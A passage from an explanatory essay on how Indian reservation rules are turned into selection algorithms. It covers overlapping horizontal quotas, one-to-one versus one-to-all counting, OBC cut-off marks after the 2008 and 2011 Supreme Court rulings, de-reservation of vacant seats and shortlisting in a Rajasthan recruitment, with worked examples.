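- m(t) is the minimum for trait t.
- r(t) is the smaller of m(t) and the number of people in A(t), since a recruiter cannot select more women than apply.
- B is a list of selected people that leaves no post empty while applicants remain.

B meets the minimums under one-to-all counting if, for every trait t, it contains at least r(t) people who have t. It meets them under one-to-one counting if there is a way to assign each person in B to at most one of her traits so that every trait t has at least r(t) people assigned to it.

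An example from Sönmez and Yenmez, with names added, shows how the two counting conventions differ. Two jobs are open, with a minimum of one woman and one disabled person. Nisha, a disabled woman, ranks first. Omkar, a man without a disability, ranks second, and Priya, a woman without a disability, ranks third. Under one-to-all counting, Nisha fills both minimums, so the other job goes to Omkar, who ranks above Priya. Under one-to-one counting, Nisha can fill only one minimum and Omkar can fill neither, so the other job goes to Priya. Hiring Nisha and Priya would meet both minimums under either convention.

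The previous section's formula for filled guarantees counts Nisha once for each of her two protected traits, so a list containing only her fills two guarantees. A program that checked lists with this formula would therefore use one-to-all counting, even though nobody had chosen it.

One-to-one counting can set minimums that are impossible to meet. If Nisha is the only woman and the only disabled person to apply, r(t) is one for both traits, so the definition requires two people when only she qualifies. An instruction to "fill each minimum for which someone qualifies" would then be impossible to carry out. Aygün and Turhan leave such cases out of their comparison. Sönmez and Yenmez avoid the problem by requiring the recruiter to fill as many guaranteed posts as possible, which here means one.

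### Filling the quotas in a fixed order

A recruiter who adopts one-to-one counting still has to decide which minimum Nisha fills. Sönmez and Yenmez show in three small examples why the obvious instruction goes wrong. That instruction is to fill the guaranteed posts in a fixed order, say women first and disabled people second, and then give any remaining posts to the highest scorers. The table adds Rafiq, a disabled man. In every row, one post is for a woman and one is for a disabled person.

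| Posts | Applicants, highest marks first | Selected if the women's post comes first | Selected if the disability post comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nisha, Omkar, Priya | Nisha, Omkar | Nisha, Priya |
| 3 | Nisha, Omkar, Priya, Rafiq | Nisha, Omkar, Rafiq | Nisha, Omkar, Priya |
| 2 | Nisha, Rafiq, Priya | Nisha, Rafiq | Nisha, Priya |

When Nisha, Omkar and Priya apply, filling the women's post first gives it to Nisha. No other applicant is disabled, so the disability minimum stays unfilled and Omkar gets the second post on his marks. Filling the disability post first gives that post to Nisha and leaves the women's post for Priya, which meets both minimums. Under the women-first order, a protected group loses a post it could have had.

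When Rafiq applies and there is a third post, both orders fill both minimums. But the women-first order selects Rafiq, while the disability-first order selects Priya, who has higher marks. The quotas don't require the recruiter to prefer Rafiq.

With two posts, filling the disability post first fails when Rafiq outranks Priya. Nisha gets the disability post and Priya gets the women's post, so Rafiq loses to someone with lower marks. If Nisha had taken the women's post, Rafiq could have had the disability post. The right order depends on who applies, so a recruiter cannot choose it in advance.

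Sönmez and Yenmez (2019), in *Affirmative Action with Overlapping Reserves*, compare the mistake to giving the only vegetable sandwich to a guest who eats anything while a vegetarian is waiting. They found the same mistake in Chile's school admissions system.

### Matching people to guaranteed posts

They solve this by postponing the decision about which minimum each person fills. The recruiter draws a graph with the applicants on one side and the guaranteed posts on the other, and connects each applicant to every post guaranteed for a trait she has. A trait-matching is a set of these connections in which no person or post appears twice. A maximum trait-matching fills as many guaranteed posts as possible, and standard algorithms find one quickly even for long lists.

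The meritorious horizontal rule uses this graph to select people within one vertical category:

1. Select the highest scorer who has a trait with a guaranteed post.
2. Go down the list and select each person who increases the number of guaranteed posts that the selected people can fill between them. Reassign people already selected to other guaranteed posts if that makes room.
3. Fill the remaining posts with the highest scorers not yet selected.

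Sönmez and Yenmez work through a case with seven applicants and five posts, of which one is reserved for a woman, one for a disabled person and one for a former soldier.

| Rank | Applicant | Traits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sanjay | none | selected in step 3 |
| 2 | Tara | woman, disabled, former soldier | selected in step 1 |
| 3 | Umesh | none | selected in step 3 |
| 4 | Varsha | woman, disabled | selected in step 2 |
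| 5 | Waheeda | woman | selected in step 2 |
| 6 | Yash | former soldier | not selected |
| 7 | Zubin | disabled | not selected |

Suppose the recruiter first puts Tara down for the women's post and Varsha for the disability post. Waheeda can fill only the women's post, but the recruiter can make room for her by moving Tara to the former soldier's post, filling all three guaranteed posts. This changes only the minimum Tara counts towards, not her job. A recruiter who had filled the women's, disability and former soldier's posts in that fixed order would have kept Tara in the women's post and selected Yash instead of Waheeda, even though Waheeda has higher marks.

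Selecting high scorers this early does not reduce the number of guaranteed posts the recruiter can fill later. If two people can each hold a guaranteed post at the same time, and so can some other group of three, then at least one of the three can always be given a post alongside the two. The rule therefore never has to drop someone to fill another post.

Sönmez and Yenmez prove that, under one-to-one counting, this is the only rule for a single category that leaves no post empty unnecessarily, fills as many guaranteed posts as possible and creates no justified envy. The best person it selects also has marks at least as high as the best person selected by any other rule that fills as many guaranteed posts, and the same is true of the second best and so on down the list.

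For a whole recruitment, this rule replaces the minimum-guarantee rule in both steps of the earlier procedure. The new two-step version is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms when people can have several traits, provided the axioms measure filled guarantees by maximum trait-matching. It is also incentive compatible.

The theorem determines who is selected and for which vertical category, but not always which minimum each person fills. If the only two people selected are disabled women, either can fill the women's minimum. This rarely matters in India, where results usually do not record a person's horizontal category. But two correct programs could label the same people differently, and someone comparing their output line by line might think one was incorrect.

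A more serious limit is that the two-step rule assumes recruiters divide each horizontal quota among the vertical categories. In a recruitment that came before the Supreme Court of India (2024), the women's quota applied within each category, but the disability quota applied to all the vacant posts together. A recruiter who fixed the open list before the class lists would not know how many disabled people the class lists would add, and so could not tell whether the open list needed another disabled candidate.

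### A quota inside another quota

Some quotas lie wholly inside others. Tamil Nadu's Public Service Commission reserves posts for poor widows within the posts for women. Central law sets separate shares for groups such as blind people within the 4% quota for disabled people. Aygün and Turhan call quotas hierarchical when, for any two traits, either nobody has both or everyone with one also has the other.

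For these quotas they propose a rule that uses one-to-all counting:

1. Start with the narrowest traits. For each, select its highest scorers until its minimum is met.
2. Move to the next wider trait. Count everyone already selected who has it, and add its highest remaining scorers only if there are still too few.
3. Repeat until the widest traits are done.
4. Fill the remaining posts with the highest remaining scorers.

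Suppose a recruiter has four posts to fill and must hire at least two women and at least one poor widow. The applicants, from highest to lowest marks, are a man, a woman, a second man, a second woman and a poor widow. Under the hierarchical rule, the widow also counts as one of the two women, so the recruiter hires her, the higher-scoring of the other two women and both men. Under one-to-one counting, the widow counts only toward the widows' minimum, so the recruiter must also hire both of the other women. That leaves one post for a man, so the second man loses out to a woman with lower marks.

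The order of the steps matters here too. A recruiter who used one-to-all counting but started with the wider trait would select the two higher-scoring women, find that neither is a poor widow, and add the widow. He would end up with three women and one man, the same people as under one-to-one counting. If the instruction lists the women's quota above the widows' quota, a program that follows it from top to bottom will make the same selection.

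Aygün and Turhan prove that, with hierarchical quotas, the list their rule selects merit-dominates every other list that meets the minimums. To compare two lists of equal length, they compare the person with the best marks on each, then the second best on each, and so on. One list merit-dominates the other if it is never worse in these comparisons and is better in at least one. In many pairs, neither list dominates, as when one has the people ranked first and fourth and the other has those ranked second and third.

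The proof turns any other acceptable list into the rule's list through a series of exchanges. Each exchange replaces someone who has the trait under consideration with someone who also has it and has higher marks. An exchange cannot break the minimum for a wider trait, because both people have that trait too. It cannot break the minimum for a narrower trait either, because the people selected to meet that minimum stay on the list. The proof also requires that the minimums for narrower traits add up to no more than the minimum for the trait that contains them, and that the minimums for the widest traits add up to no more than the number of posts.

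The same paper measures the trade-off between the two conventions. Every list that meets the minimums under one-to-one counting also meets them under one-to-all counting, so the hierarchical rule's list is at least as good on marks as any one-to-one list. However, one-to-one counting requires more members of the protected groups. With 100 posts, a 4% quota for disabled people and a 1% quota for blind people within it, one-to-all counting requires four disabled people, at least one of them blind, while one-to-one counting requires five. These are minimums. If many disabled applicants have high marks, both conventions may select more, and the difference may disappear.

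Aygün and Turhan argue that one-to-one counting adds each 1% share to the 4% quota for disabled people, although the law describes the shares as part of that quota. The Government of Odisha's *Reservation and other concessions for the Persons with Disabilities* (2021), which carries out the 2016 national law in that state, supports their reading. It reserves 4% for disabled people, "of which" each of four groups gets 1%. A recruiter who treated the total and the four shares as five separate minimums under one-to-one counting would need eight disabled people for every 100 posts.

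But a drafter could avoid this and keep one-to-one counting. Since the four shares use up the whole 4%, she could list only the shares, and the recruiter would need four people. If the only share were for blind people, she could list one post for a blind person and three for people with any disability. That gives the same result as the hierarchical rule as long as a blind person applies. If none does, the hierarchical rule still selects four disabled people, but the rewritten list guarantees only three.

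In Odisha, an unfilled disability post stays empty until the next recruitment year. If no suitable person is available then either, the employer may transfer it to another disability group, and anyone else may fill it only after that. Neither choice rule has a step for keeping a post empty, so a program would need a separate instruction to do this.

The hierarchy also depends on how recruiters record disabilities. The Odisha resolution places deaf-blind people in the group that covers multiple disabilities. If an application form let a deaf-blind applicant count as both blind and deaf, those groups would overlap without one containing the other, and the rule would no longer apply.

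### When the groups cross

Women and disabled people are overlapping groups, and neither contains the other. Because of this, one-to-all counting, in which a person counts toward every quota they qualify for, makes one applicant's chances depend on another's in a way that ordinary competition does not.

Aygün and Turhan prove this with an example of four people and two posts, which can be retold with the names used earlier. One post is for a woman and one is for a disabled person, and the order of marks is now Omkar, Nisha, Priya, Rafiq. Nisha fills both minimums, so Omkar gets the other post. If Nisha withdraws, the recruiter must select Priya and Rafiq, so Omkar loses his post because a competitor left. Economists call Omkar and Nisha complements. Sönmez and Yenmez mention a study by Hughes, which found that men from the majority support women from minorities as candidates in some countries.

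The dependence becomes a greater problem when several offices recruit at once and applicants prefer some offices to others. An allocation is stable if no applicant prefers another office that would also choose her. Suppose a second office recruits alongside the one in the example. It has one post and no quotas, and it ranks Omkar above Nisha. Nisha prefers the second office, Omkar prefers the first, and Priya and Rafiq will work only at the first.

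1. If Nisha works for the neighbour, the original office must take Priya and Rafiq, so Omkar has no job.
2. Omkar applies to the neighbour, which prefers him and dismisses Nisha.
3. Nisha goes to the original office and fills both minimums there. That office can now take Omkar, and he moves to it.
4. The neighbour's post is empty, so Nisha moves to it, and the original office must again take Priya and Rafiq.

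Aygün and Turhan check every possible allocation in this example and find that none is stable. They add that crossing groups do not always have this effect, which depends on the quotas and on who applies. A single recruitment for identical posts avoids the problem because nobody has another office to move to.

Even a single recruitment can have more than one acceptable list, however. If the marks were instead Omkar 90, Priya 70, Rafiq 65 and Nisha 60, a list of Priya and Rafiq would fill both minimums, and so would a list of Omkar and Nisha. Neither list dominates the other on marks, and neither creates justified envy, because replacing any one person with a higher scorer would leave a minimum unfilled. Sönmez and Yenmez studied one-to-all counting with two traits and found that in such cases the recruiter can take either one person with each trait, or one person with both traits and one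 with neither. In one of their examples, with 16 applicants for eight posts, three lists satisfy their conditions.

Economists have since proposed ways to choose between such lists, but these can give different results. *Fairness Under Affirmative Action Policies with Overlapping Reserves* selects a list whose lowest mark is as high as possible. That favours Priya and Rafiq, whose lowest mark is 65, over Omkar and Nisha, whose lowest is 60. Rouault (2025), in *Affirmative Action with Overlapping Reserves*, instead maximises total marks among the fair lists that meet the minimums. If fairness means the absence of justified envy as Sönmez and Yenmez define it, this favours Omkar and Nisha, with 150 marks against 135. An instruction to use one-to-all counting and "respect merit" is compatible with both methods, even though they select entirely different people here.

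Sönmez and Yenmez also object that one-to-all counting is computationally hard, though they do not prove it in their 2022 article. With many traits, it can be hard to find out whether any group that fits into the available posts can meet every minimum, because one person can fill several minimums and the minimums may add up to more than the number of posts. This is a form of the set cover problem, and no known method solves every large case quickly. But an Indian recruitment usually has only a few horizontal groups. Five traits give 32 combinations, and a program only has to decide how many people to take from each, starting with the highest scorers. Ordinary optimisation software can usually do that. The possibility of several acceptable lists is a better reason for caution, because more computing power does not remove it.

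### What recruiters do

Sönmez and Yenmez chose one-to-one counting partly because it gives a unique answer that a recruiter can compute quickly, and partly because they thought it was closer to Indian practice. In their 2022 article, they report one recruitment whose rules explicitly adopted it and none whose rules clearly adopted the alternative. They add that many recruiters announce a number of posts for each combination of vertical category and trait, which they think implies one-to-one counting.

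The notice in the West Bengal electricity company's case is of this type. According to the judgment published by Verdictum (2026), its unreserved posts included four for what the state calls the exempted category and one each for former soldiers, sportspeople and people with low vision. A reader cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a former soldier with low vision may fill two of the minimums, though it is natural to read such a list as calling for seven different people.

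Odisha's rules show how weak this inference is. The Government of Odisha's *Principles to be followed on Vertical and Horizontal reservation* (2021) also divides the women's quota among the vertical categories and calculates a number for each. Yet it also counts disabled women selected under the disability quota towards the women's quota in the same category. Its worked example has the same effect: if a recruitment is one disabled person short, the official takes the highest-ranked disabled candidate and places that person in the men's or women's part of the list.

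This supports Aygün and Turhan's statement that Odisha requires one-to-all counting. The state first issued the circular in January 2021, before Sönmez and Yenmez finished their article that October, so their failure to find an example does not show that none existed. In November 2021 the state reissued the circular, complaining that some offices were ignoring its principles and that lawsuits were increasing.

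Odisha's disability quota would be impossible to fill if each person could count towards only one requirement. The state reserves 4% of posts for disabled people, with 1% for each of four groups, and earmarks 1% out of the same 4% for disabled women. With 100 posts, each group gets one, and one of the four people hired must be a woman. Counting her separately would require five people for four posts. A blind woman therefore has to count both as the blind person and as the disabled woman. She also counts towards the total for disabled people and, under the circular, towards the women's quota.

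Aygün and Turhan cite Odisha as an example of one-to-all counting, but their hierarchical rule does not work there because blind people and disabled women are crossing groups, as are women and disabled people. The state's circular has little guidance on the resulting choices. Officials must select the missing disabled person and make "necessary adjustments", the phrase the Supreme Court used in 1992 without explaining it.

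Odisha's documents also conflict, as the 2007 judgment and the Department of Personnel & Training do, over disabled candidates who, like Nisha, win a post on their marks alone. Under the circular, she fills both minimums. Under the Government of Odisha's disability resolution, issued a month later, she fills only the women's minimum, and the recruiter must find another disabled person. One-to-one counting would give the same result, but here the reason is that she won the post on her marks alone, not that she has two traits. If she got in through a relaxed standard, she would fill both minimums.

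For nested quotas, one-to-all counting is the better reading, because a share "of" a quota is part of it. The law is less clear about crossing groups. Under both the Supreme Court's 2007 judgment and the Gujarat steps, officials must count the women already on the list, including any disabled woman, whatever other minimum she fills. Taken literally, that also favours one-to-all counting, but neither court was thinking of a candidate with two traits. A state that wants its quotas to reach more people has good reason to choose one-to-one counting, and Aygün and Turhan recommend it where representation matters more than marks. A recruiter who has to choose should do so before the applications arrive, because afterwards everyone can see whether the choice gives the job to Omkar or to Priya.

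## "Ten marks below": the admission cut-off for Other Backward Classes

Indian colleges use "cut-off marks" in two ways. It can mean the minimum mark a college requires to consider an applicant, which is announced before anyone applies. It can also mean the mark of the last person admitted, which nobody knows until the seats are full. In a popular course the first might be 40% and the second 85%. In 2008 the Supreme Court limited how far the cut-off for Other Backward Classes (OBCs) could fall below the general cut-off, but it did not clarify until 2011 which meaning it intended.

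### From a recommendation to an order

A 2006 law reserved 27% of the seats in central colleges and universities for OBCs. Five Supreme Court judges upheld it in April 2008 in *Ashoka Kumar Thakur v. Union of India*, but some of them worried about academic standards. Justice Pasayat, writing for himself and one colleague, asked the government to consider a cut-off for OBC applicants, and suggested as an illustration five marks below the "minimum eligibility marks" for general applicants. Justice Bhandari wanted the OBC cut-off to be no more than 10 marks below the general one, and added in one passage that this was "only a recommendation". Both opinions would have let general-category students take any seats that OBC applicants left empty. Neither the cut-off nor the use of empty seats was among the points on which all five judges agreed.

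The litigant P.V. Indiresan then asked the Court to make both points binding. In the Supreme Court of India's *P.V.Indiresan & Ors. versus Union of India* (2008), the same five judges set the "maximum cut-off marks" for OBCs at 10% below those for general-category candidates. They also told colleges to try to fill vacant OBC seats with other eligible students, in order of merit, by the end of that month.

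The judges' order turned Bhandari's recommendation of ten marks into a requirement of ten per cent. It also set a "maximum" cut-off for OBCs. Taken literally, that is a ceiling on the cut-off, so a college could have admitted OBC applicants with any mark, however low. A program that applied the sentence as written would have enforced the ceiling, but human readers understood that the judges meant a floor. Three days later, the government told colleges not to let the OBC cut-off fall more than ten per cent below the general one.

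### What the university did with it

Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU) in Delhi decided that the general cut-off was the mark of the last student admitted under the general category. It filled the general seats first and then admitted only OBC applicants whose marks were within 10% of that student's. Unfilled OBC seats went to other applicants.

In June 2010 the university's deans changed their minds and announced fixed minimum marks for the coming year. The minimums for research degrees were 40 out of 100 for general-category applicants, 36 for OBCs, and 30 for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and disabled applicants. A students' association threatened contempt proceedings, the university took legal advice, and in July the deans went back to the old method. Two OBC applicants, one for language degrees and one for theatre studies, then sued in the Delhi High Court.

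In a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, the government said that JNU had reserved 596 seats for OBCs in that year's admissions and converted 200 of them, about a third, because OBC candidates were not available (*Review of JNU Admission Policy*, 2011). The answer does not separate courses with too few OBC applicants from courses where the university's method had excluded them. But at least the two students who sued were available in the ordinary sense, since both had met the minimums announced in June.

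The High Court ruled for them. Endlaw (2010), in *Apurva & Anr. vs Union Of India & Anr*, wrote that the university's method made the reservation "illusory". Popular courses in Delhi that accepted applications at 50% often filled up with students who scored above 85%, so an OBC applicant would need more than 75% to use a quota meant for people who could not compete at that level. General-category students could defeat the quota by scoring very high. Parliament had also ordered colleges to add seats so that the OBC quota would not reduce the number left for everyone else. If OBC seats then went to general-category students, those students would have more seats than before the law.

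### The Court's answer in 2011

Indiresan appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing for the university's method, and lost. In *P.V.Indiresan vs Union Of India & Ors*, Raveendran (2011), who had signed the 2008 order, held that "cut-off marks" in that order meant the minimum that a college announces in advance. If that minimum is 50% for general-category applicants, the minimum for OBC applicants may not be below 45%.

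The judgment gives an example with 100 seats, 27 of them reserved for OBCs. The announced minimum for OBCs is 45%, and the last student admitted to an open seat has 80%. Under the university's method, OBC applicants need 72%. Only 20 OBC applicants without an open seat reach that mark. The other seven OBC seats therefore become open seats, although another 55 OBC applicants have between 46% and 71%.

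Raveendran called this method "arbitrary and discriminatory". JNU had announced a minimum mark for general-category applicants before they applied, but it set the OBC minimum only after the general seats were full. An OBC applicant with 70% could be refused a place in a course with an announced minimum of 40% because other applicants had done well. In his view, a college may not reject a qualified applicant for missing a cut-off that nobody could have known when admissions opened.

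His argument from the wording is weaker. The phrase "cut-off marks" occurs three times in one paragraph of the 2008 order, and he gave it a different meaning each time: the minimum for OBCs, the permitted gap between the two minimums, and the minimum for the general category. Pasayat was clearly writing about minimum eligibility marks, but Bhandari's opinion can be read either way. When making his recommendation, Bhandari predicted that cut-off marks "would likely drop considerably in order to fill the 27% quota" once richer OBC families were excluded, which sounds like the mark of the last person admitted. The university therefore made a reasonable guess about what the words meant, and the better objection to its interpretation is the effect on applicants.

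The judgment also settled that "10%" meant a tenth of the general minimum. Raveendran lowered 50 to 45 and 40 to 36, whereas Endlaw had subtracted ten percentage points, going from 85% to 75%. The two methods differ most when the minimum is low. For JNU's research degrees, subtracting ten marks from the general minimum of 40 would have given OBCs a minimum of 30, the same as for Scheduled Castes. Raveendran believed that the judges of 2008 had wanted the OBC minimum to lie between the general and Scheduled Caste minimums.

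The Court required colleges to fill OBC seats with OBC students and let vacant seats become general category seats "only if" no OBC students with the announced minimum were left. It let completed conversions for 2011 stand and gave colleges 13 more days to fill the remaining seats. Bhandari had also asked the government to set up a committee on OBC cut-offs. According to the Lok Sabha's *Cut Off Marks for OBC Students* (2012), the government had not set one up and considered it unnecessary after the 2011 judgment.

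### A cut-off that moves

Turning an unfilled reserved seat into one that others can take is called de-reservation. The university's method leaves open whether a student who gets a de-reserved OBC seat counts as the last open admission, and the Court never had to decide this.

Suppose a college has two open seats and two OBC seats, and the minimum for an OBC seat is 10 marks below the mark of the last applicant admitted to an open seat. The general-category applicants have 95, 90, 84 and 80 marks, and the OBC applicants have 82 and 78.

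1. The open seats go to the applicants with 95 and 90, so the OBC minimum is 80.
2. The applicant with 82 takes an OBC seat. The one with 78 is not eligible, so the other OBC seat converts and goes to the applicant with 84.
3. If converted seats count, the last open admission is now 84 and the OBC minimum falls to 74. The applicant with 78 is eligible for the seat that the college has just given away.
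4. If she gets it back, the applicant with 84 loses his place, the cut-off returns to 90, and she is ineligible again.

A program told to repeat these steps until nothing changes would never stop. The table compares the three interpretations. For the last one, it assumes that the college had announced a general minimum of 50.

| Meaning of the general cut-off | OBC minimum | Who gets the four seats |
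|---|---|---|
| Last admission to an original open seat (JNU) | 80 | 95, 90, 84, 82 |
| Last admission to any open seat, including converted ones | alternates between 80 and 74 | no settled list |
| Minimum announced in advance (Supreme Court, 2011) | 45 | 95, 90, 82, 78 |

Better programming would not remove the loop, because Aygün and Turhan (2026), in *Reconciling Affirmative Action and Merit in India*, prove that when converted seats count, no rule can always meet four requirements at once. They write λ for the permitted gap (10 marks here), and c can stand for the lowest mark of anyone in an open seat, including a converted one.

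1. Over-and-above: the highest scorers get the original open seats, whatever their class.
2. Fairness: nobody gets an open seat while someone with higher marks has no seat, and nobody gets a class's seat while a higher scorer from that class has none.
3. Cut-off: an OBC applicant with fewer than c − λ marks cannot hold an OBC seat. One with at least c − λ may be left without a seat only if every OBC seat has an OBC student in it.
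4. De-reservation: no open or OBC seat stays empty while any applicant is without a seat.

Their proof needs only one open seat, one OBC seat and three applicants. Two are general-category applicants with 100 and 90 marks, and the third is an OBC applicant with 89. Under the first requirement, the applicant with 100 gets an open seat, which leaves four possible lists.

| Who gets a seat | Requirement broken |
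|---|---|
| 100 (open), 89 (OBC) | Cut-off: the OBC minimum is 90, and she has 89 |
| 100 (open), 90 (converted) | Cut-off: the minimum is now 80, so she is eligible but has no seat |
| 100 (open), 89 (converted) | Fairness: the applicant with 90 has no seat |
| 100 (open) | De-reservation: a seat is empty while two people wait |

The six-applicant example has no acceptable list either, but the conflict depends on who applies. If the weaker OBC applicant had 73 marks instead of 78, she would fall below both possible minimums, and the college could convert the seat without conflict. Someone who tested the rules only on lists like that would miss the problem. The theorem also concerns an interpretation that the Court has since ruled out for central colleges, so it does not show that the current law contradicts itself. According to Aygün and Turhan, the designers of the admission system for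 engineering colleges did use this interpretation (a later section describes their algorithm).

JNU avoided the loop by ignoring converted seats, but its method has another fault. If the weaker OBC applicant scores 81 instead of 78, both OBC applicants clear the minimum of 80, and the general-category applicant with 84 gets no seat. If a new general-category applicant with 97 then applies, the open seats go to the applicants with 97 and 95, and the OBC minimum rises to 85. Both OBC seats convert and go to the applicants with 90 and 84. The arrival of a stronger competitor has gained the applicant with 84 a seat and lost both OBC applicants theirs. Endlaw had warned about this. Aygün and Turhan prove that the problem comes from combining a moving cut-off with de-reservation.

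Without de-reservation, a moving cut-off can leave seats empty. In another of their examples, a college has one open seat and two OBC seats. It admits a general-category applicant who scored 90 and OBC applicants who scored 85 and 84. If someone who scored 100 also applies, the OBC minimum rises from 80 to 90 and both OBC seats stay empty, so the college admits one student instead of three.

In the first version of a 2022 paper, the economists Sönmez and Ünver instead treated the ten marks as a bonus for OBC applicants, who would then compete with everyone else for the OBC seats. *Inconsistency of Score-Elevated Reserve Policy for Indian Affirmative Action* (Aygün and Turhan, 2023) gives a case in which this breaks the limit. An OBC applicant with 89 marks gets 10 more and beats the best applicant still waiting, a general-category applicant with 98. But the limit is measured from the last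 applicant admitted to an open seat, who has 100, so the gap is 11.

An announced minimum removes all these problems because nothing that happens during admissions can change who is eligible.

### When to fill a converted seat

The 2011 judgment specifies when colleges may convert a seat, but not at what stage they should fill it. In a forward transfer, the college fills the converted seat after filling every class's own seats. In a backward transfer, it adds the seat to the open ones and reruns the whole procedure. If an OBC student who held an OBC seat then moves to an open one, another OBC seat may fall vacant, and the college converts that one too. The process has to end because converted seats never change back.

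Aygün and Turhan compare the two methods in an example with seven seats: three open, one for Scheduled Castes, one for Scheduled Tribes and two for OBCs. The minimum mark for OBC candidates is 80. Only one OBC candidate applies, so one OBC seat becomes an open seat.

| Applicant | Forward transfer | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 99 and 98, general category | open seats | open seats |
| 97, Scheduled Caste | Scheduled Caste seat | open seat |
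| 96, general category | converted seat | nothing |
| 85, OBC | OBC seat | OBC seat |
| 84, Scheduled Tribe | Scheduled Tribe seat | Scheduled Tribe seat |
| 83, Scheduled Caste | nothing | Scheduled Caste seat |

Either the applicant with 96 or the one with 83 gets the last place. The researchers prove that, with an announced minimum, the forward transfer always merit-dominates the alternatives, including methods that fill some converted seats early and others late. This means that if the students admitted under each method are ranked by marks, the student at any given rank under the forward transfer never has lower marks than the student at that rank under an alternative. By the time the college fills the converted seats, high scorers from the reserved classes have already taken their own classes' seats, so the converted seats go to the best of everyone left.

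They recommend the forward transfer for this reason, but it is hard to reconcile with the 1992 principle that reserved-class candidates who succeed on merit do not use up their class's quota. In the example, the Scheduled Caste applicant with 97 holds her class's only seat, while someone with 96 holds a converted one. If a converted seat counts as an open seat, she had the better claim to it, and the applicant with 83 should have had the Scheduled Caste seat. The forward transfer would then break Sönmez and Yenmez's fourth axiom, under which a person uses a class's post only if she has no claim to an open one. Aygün and Turhan avoid this conflict because their over-and-above requirement protects only the original open seats. The Court did not say whether a converted seat counts as an open seat, and the lawfulness of the forward transfer depends on the answer.

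The Court said that the seats become "general category seats". Taken literally, that would bar Scheduled Caste applicants from them. Aygün and Turhan take the phrase to mean open seats. This fits the 2008 instruction to fill the seats with "other eligible students" in order of merit, and the Court often confuses the two terms. Aygün and Turhan report in their 2023 paper that colleges across India have followed inconsistent practices.

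The 2011 ruling can also lower the marks of the students admitted. With forward transfers, JNU's method and the Court's admit the same number of students. When JNU's minimum is stricter, the students admitted under its method have marks at least as high, because some converted seats go to higher scorers from outside the OBCs. JNU's minimum is likely to be stricter in selective courses. In the 2025 entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology, the announced minimums were 74 marks out of 360 for the common list and 66 for OBCs, far below what many courses required for admission.

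### An empty seat in Panchkula

Judges still disagree about who may convert a reserved seat and how late. In 2025 a government hospital in Panchkula, Haryana, had one radiology training seat for doctors with a diploma, and it was reserved for an OBC candidate. No OBC candidate passed the examination in that subject. Aditi Panwar, a general-category doctor ranked 142nd, listed the seat as her first choice anyway, but the National Board of Examinations in Medical Sciences, which runs the admissions, offered her one at a private hospital instead. She refused it and went to the Delhi High Court, where a single judge ordered the Board to convert the Panchkula seat and offer it, in order of merit, to everyone who had listed it.

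The Board appealed, and in May 2026 the two judges disagreed. Shukla (2026), in *National Board of Examinations in Medical Sciences versus Dr. Aditi Panwar*, would have let the conversion go ahead, though he thought the central government should carry it out. He relied on the judgments of 2008 and 2011 and on the public interest in filling medical seats, but accepted that arguably no statute or government instruction required the conversion. Justice Hari Shankar replied that a court cannot order de-reservation without such a provision. He did not discuss the 2011 judgment. He also pointed out that other doctors may have wanted the seat but not listed it because they knew it was reserved. Under the Board's policy, the seat would have moved to a pool for medical graduates, where he expected it to stay reserved for an OBC candidate.

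Aygün and Turhan cite the May ruling as confirming that vacant OBC seats convert. But only one of the two judges took that view, and a third judge decided the appeal against Panwar in July. Mehta (2026), in *National Board of Examinations in Medical Sciences versus Dr. Aditi Panwar*, held that a court can sometimes order a conversion, but not once the Board has published its list of seats and candidates have filled in their choices. Converting the seat after that would reward Panwar for listing a place she could not claim and disadvantage higher-ranked doctors who had followed the rules. By July, an interim order had kept the seat empty for a year.

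For the future, Mehta ordered the Board to arrange de-reservation in advance, with the state's approval, whenever fewer candidates from a reserved category pass than there are seats for them. The order covers Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and disabled candidates as well as OBCs. Like the 2011 judgment, it protects applicants from rules that change after they have acted. But the Board cannot foresee every vacancy. As Mehta noted, a successful candidate may fail to report or turn out to have faulty documents, and by then everyone else has made their choices.

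## Shortlists and concessions: who has qualified on merit?

In many Indian recruitments, the recruiter sets a written test, invites the best performers to a second test or an interview, and draws up the final list from those who remain. Under the rule in the earlier sections, open posts on that final list go to the highest scorers, whatever their class. The rule doesn't specify who may take the second test, or whether someone who needed a higher age limit or a lower pass mark to get that far has won an open post on merit.

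### Separate shortlists in Rajasthan

In August 2022 the Rajasthan High Court advertised 2,756 posts for clerks in its own offices, the district courts and related bodies. Candidates took a written test worth 300 marks. The High Court then invited the top scorers, up to five for every post in each category, to a typing test worth 100 marks. The final ranking used the total from both tests.

When it published the written results in May 2023, several reserved categories had higher cut-offs than the general category. The legal database Casemine lists them:

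| Category | Lowest written mark invited to the typing test |
|---|---|
| General | 196.3451 |
| Scheduled Castes | 202.4398 |
| Most Backward Classes (a separate category in Rajasthan) | 203.3569 |
| Economically Weaker Sections | 224.5384 |
| Other Backward Classes (OBCs) | 230.4431 |

An OBC candidate with 229 marks could not take the typing test, while a general-category candidate with 197 could. The High Court had filled the general shortlist only with general-category candidates, so each category's cut-off depended on how many strong candidates competed within it.

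If the High Court had first filled the open shortlist from all classes, no reserved class could have had a higher cut-off than the open list, because everyone left over would have had at most the mark of the last person on it. (This leaves aside the separate lists for women and other horizontal groups.) A higher cut-off for a reserved class therefore shows that the recruiter kept some members of that class off the open list, though there may be a lawful reason for that.

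A smaller example shows what changes. There is one open post and one OBC post, and the recruiter invites two candidates for each.

| Applicant | Written mark | Separate shortlists | Open shortlist first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil, general category | 260 | general list | open list |
| Bina, OBC | 250 | OBC list | open list |
| Chetan, OBC | 240 | OBC list | OBC list |
| Divya, OBC | 230 | not invited | OBC list |
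| Farhan, general category | 200 | general list | not invited |

Suppose the recruiter uses separate shortlists and Farhan types very well. He scores 295 in total, ahead of Anil with 290, Bina with 285 and Chetan with 280. Farhan gets the open post and Bina gets the OBC post. The list looks correct from the totals, because the highest scorer has the open post and the best OBC candidate has the other. Divya has no total, so nobody who checks the totals will notice that she should have taken the typing test instead of Farhan.

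An AI agent given only the totals and told to fill the open posts on merit would produce the same list. The instruction has to cover every stage where the recruiter drops candidates, and anyone checking the result needs the marks from each stage.

### The High Court against itself

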